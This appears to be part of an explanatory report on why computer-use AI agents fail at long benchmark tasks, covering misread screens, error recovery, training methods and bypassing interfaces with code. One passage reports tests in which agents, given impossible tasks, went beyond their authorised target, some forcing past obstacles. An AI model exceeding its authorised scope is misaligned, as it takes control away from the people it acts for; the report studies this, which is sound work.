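Hidden information affects far more tasks than moving screens do. In 43 of the 108 tasks, the agent must work out something the instruction doesn't state, and 39 contain conflicting or outdated records. The agent may go wrong before reaching the hidden information, so a low score on such a task doesn't prove that this information caused the failure. The researchers therefore reviewed the runs of three models and labelled each difficulty as handled, responsible for the failure, or untested.

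The same analysis estimated how agents divided their effort. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on error recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Across the models, finding things on the screen took 15.5% and checking results took 9.8%.

An agent that makes no mistakes has nothing to repair, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault. But these agents left most tasks unfinished, so they clearly had errors to find. *OSWORLD 2.0* predicts that more checking and repair would bring large gains. The formula above supports this prediction for long tasks, but the study didn't test it, and an agent told to check more might confirm its own mistakes.

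### Misread screens

Misreading the screen was the main remaining error in the office study. Retries did little to fix it, probably because an agent that misreads a small digit once will often misread it again.

Agents can read every number correctly and still use one in the wrong place. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents used dimensions from an engineering drawing to build a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry, because they didn't keep track of which dimension belonged to which part. A similar error on an expense form would be reading every figure on a receipt correctly but entering the subtotal as the total.

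Misreading explains most of the points the top models lost on the office tasks, but they lost only two or three points in total, so its share of the loss can make it seem more common than it is. That share has grown partly because the same models no longer lose points in other ways. The visual work in OSWorld 2.0 is much more demanding, with 45 tasks that depend on precise shapes or positions. On those tasks, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2% and Opus 4.7 had 43.9%.

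### What has changed in the newest models

Errors in operating the page have declined the most, and most of the models Artificial Analysis audited no longer lost points to them. Repetition is probably rarer too, since an agent that often got stuck in loops could hardly score 98%. It still happens on longer tasks, though. On OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 took 59 irrelevant steps in a row.

Agents have also become faster. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and had a partial score of 72.6%, compared with 75 minutes and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times cover whole tasks, so they don't show how long the model takes to click a button after seeing it. If that delay is long enough, GPT-6 Astra could still miss a pop-up that moves.

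Agents may also behave differently now when they are stuck. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging because some agents used to force their way past obstacles, but it is one developer's test of its own models.

Losing track of long tasks remains the largest problem. Fable 5.1's strict score of 41.7% is about twice the best score from June. If the tasks were the same length, the formula above implies that the rate of unrepaired errors fell by about 45%. The rate would have to fall by a further 88% for the agent to complete 90% of the tasks. Agents have improved rapidly, but they still make far too many errors to be left alone with work of this length.

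No breakdown of failures by cause appears to have been published for the latest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both models as better at using computers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two leading models in its title and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The test covered general work, so it provides little evidence about whether browser control was the weak point.

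### More reasoning and better training

The simplest remedy is to let the model think for longer, but this is expensive. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about six times as many tokens per task as GPT-5.5. Its strict completion rate was 20.6%, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5, but it cost about $72.40 per task, compared with $25.50. The cost per completed task was therefore roughly $351 for Opus and $196 for GPT-5.5. The two models differ in other ways, so extra reasoning may not explain all of the difference in completion rates.

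Another approach is to train agents on runs that ended well. Successful runs are rare on hard tasks, and a failed run doesn't show which step caused the failure. *ENVS*, by Zhou and colleagues, looks for more successes before training begins:

1. The model proposes several possible next actions, and the software groups those that are roughly the same, such as clicks in nearly the same place.
2. The search follows the most popular groups, up to a set limit. Each extra branch gets its own virtual machine, which first replays the earlier steps.
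3. OSWorld's grader checks where each branch ends, and the software discards the failures.
4. The model trains on every step of the successful runs.

Easy tasks and long runs would otherwise dominate the training data, so each step has a weight:

w = (1 − s)^β ÷ T, up to a fixed maximum

Here s is the share of searches that succeeded on the task, T is the number of training steps collected for it, and β controls how strongly the method favours hard tasks. Before the maximum applies, the weights of a task's steps add up to (1 − s)^β. With β = 1, they add up to 0.1 for a task that the search solved 90% of the time and 0.8 for one that it solved 20% of the time.

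The researchers compared ENVS with ARPO, a method in which the model learns from fresh attempts throughout training. Both started from the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded at least once in eight attempts:

| Tasks | Original model | ARPO | ENVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 used in training | 73.3% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| 214 others | 2.3% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| 86 used in training, with interruptions | 66.3% | 62.8% | 88.4% |
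| 214 others, with interruptions | 1.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

ENVS also used fewer GPU-hours, 138 to 153 compared with 184 to 192. But most of its gain came on tasks the model had practised. On unfamiliar tasks with interruptions, its successes rose from 4 to 11 out of 214, no better than ARPO. This is weak evidence that the model learned a general recovery skill.

Following only the popular actions saves computing, but it may discard the unusual action that a stuck agent needs, such as a double click. Training on uninterrupted successful runs also made an agent worse at declining requests that don't fit the screen. Its score on a test of this fell from 14.8% to 1.9%, but it was 16.7% when some of the training runs had interruptions. The version trained only on uninterrupted runs scored slightly higher on ordinary tasks, so a developer who measured only task completion would have preferred it.

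### Replacing clicks with code

Agents can avoid many interface problems by bypassing the interface. In the hotel task with the moving pop-up, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the booking form sends its data, and sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and an Opus model both bought a train ticket in a similar way. Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the interface on most tasks because they can't use it as well as people do.

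That seems too strong. *OSWORLD 2.0* counted such bypassing in about a third of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files or direct requests of some kind. The newest models click accurately on ordinary pages, so an agent that writes code today may do so because code is quicker.

Agents that use code fail in their own ways. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 (19% against 31%) but completed fewer tasks overall. Direct edits often produced a nearly correct result but broke a rule that the program would have enforced. Switching between approaches didn't help either. MiniMax M3, which switched most often, scored zero on 45% of tasks, though it was also a weaker model.

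The two companies also disagree about cost. Steelman Labs argues that clicking would be cheaper than working out how a website communicates with its server, while Artificial Analysis found that using code cost a third to a half as much as using the browser. They could both be right, because the agents in the office study could edit the files directly, whereas an agent on an unfamiliar website first has to discover how it works. Steelman proposes using one model for planning and a separate, fast one for moving and clicking, but it provides only a demonstration video and no success rates.

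When a website has an official API, an agent can use it instead of clicking through pages and guessing how they work. If the expense portal had one, the agent could submit the date, amount and project code in a single request, without handling a calendar or pop-up, but it could still take the wrong fare from the receipt.
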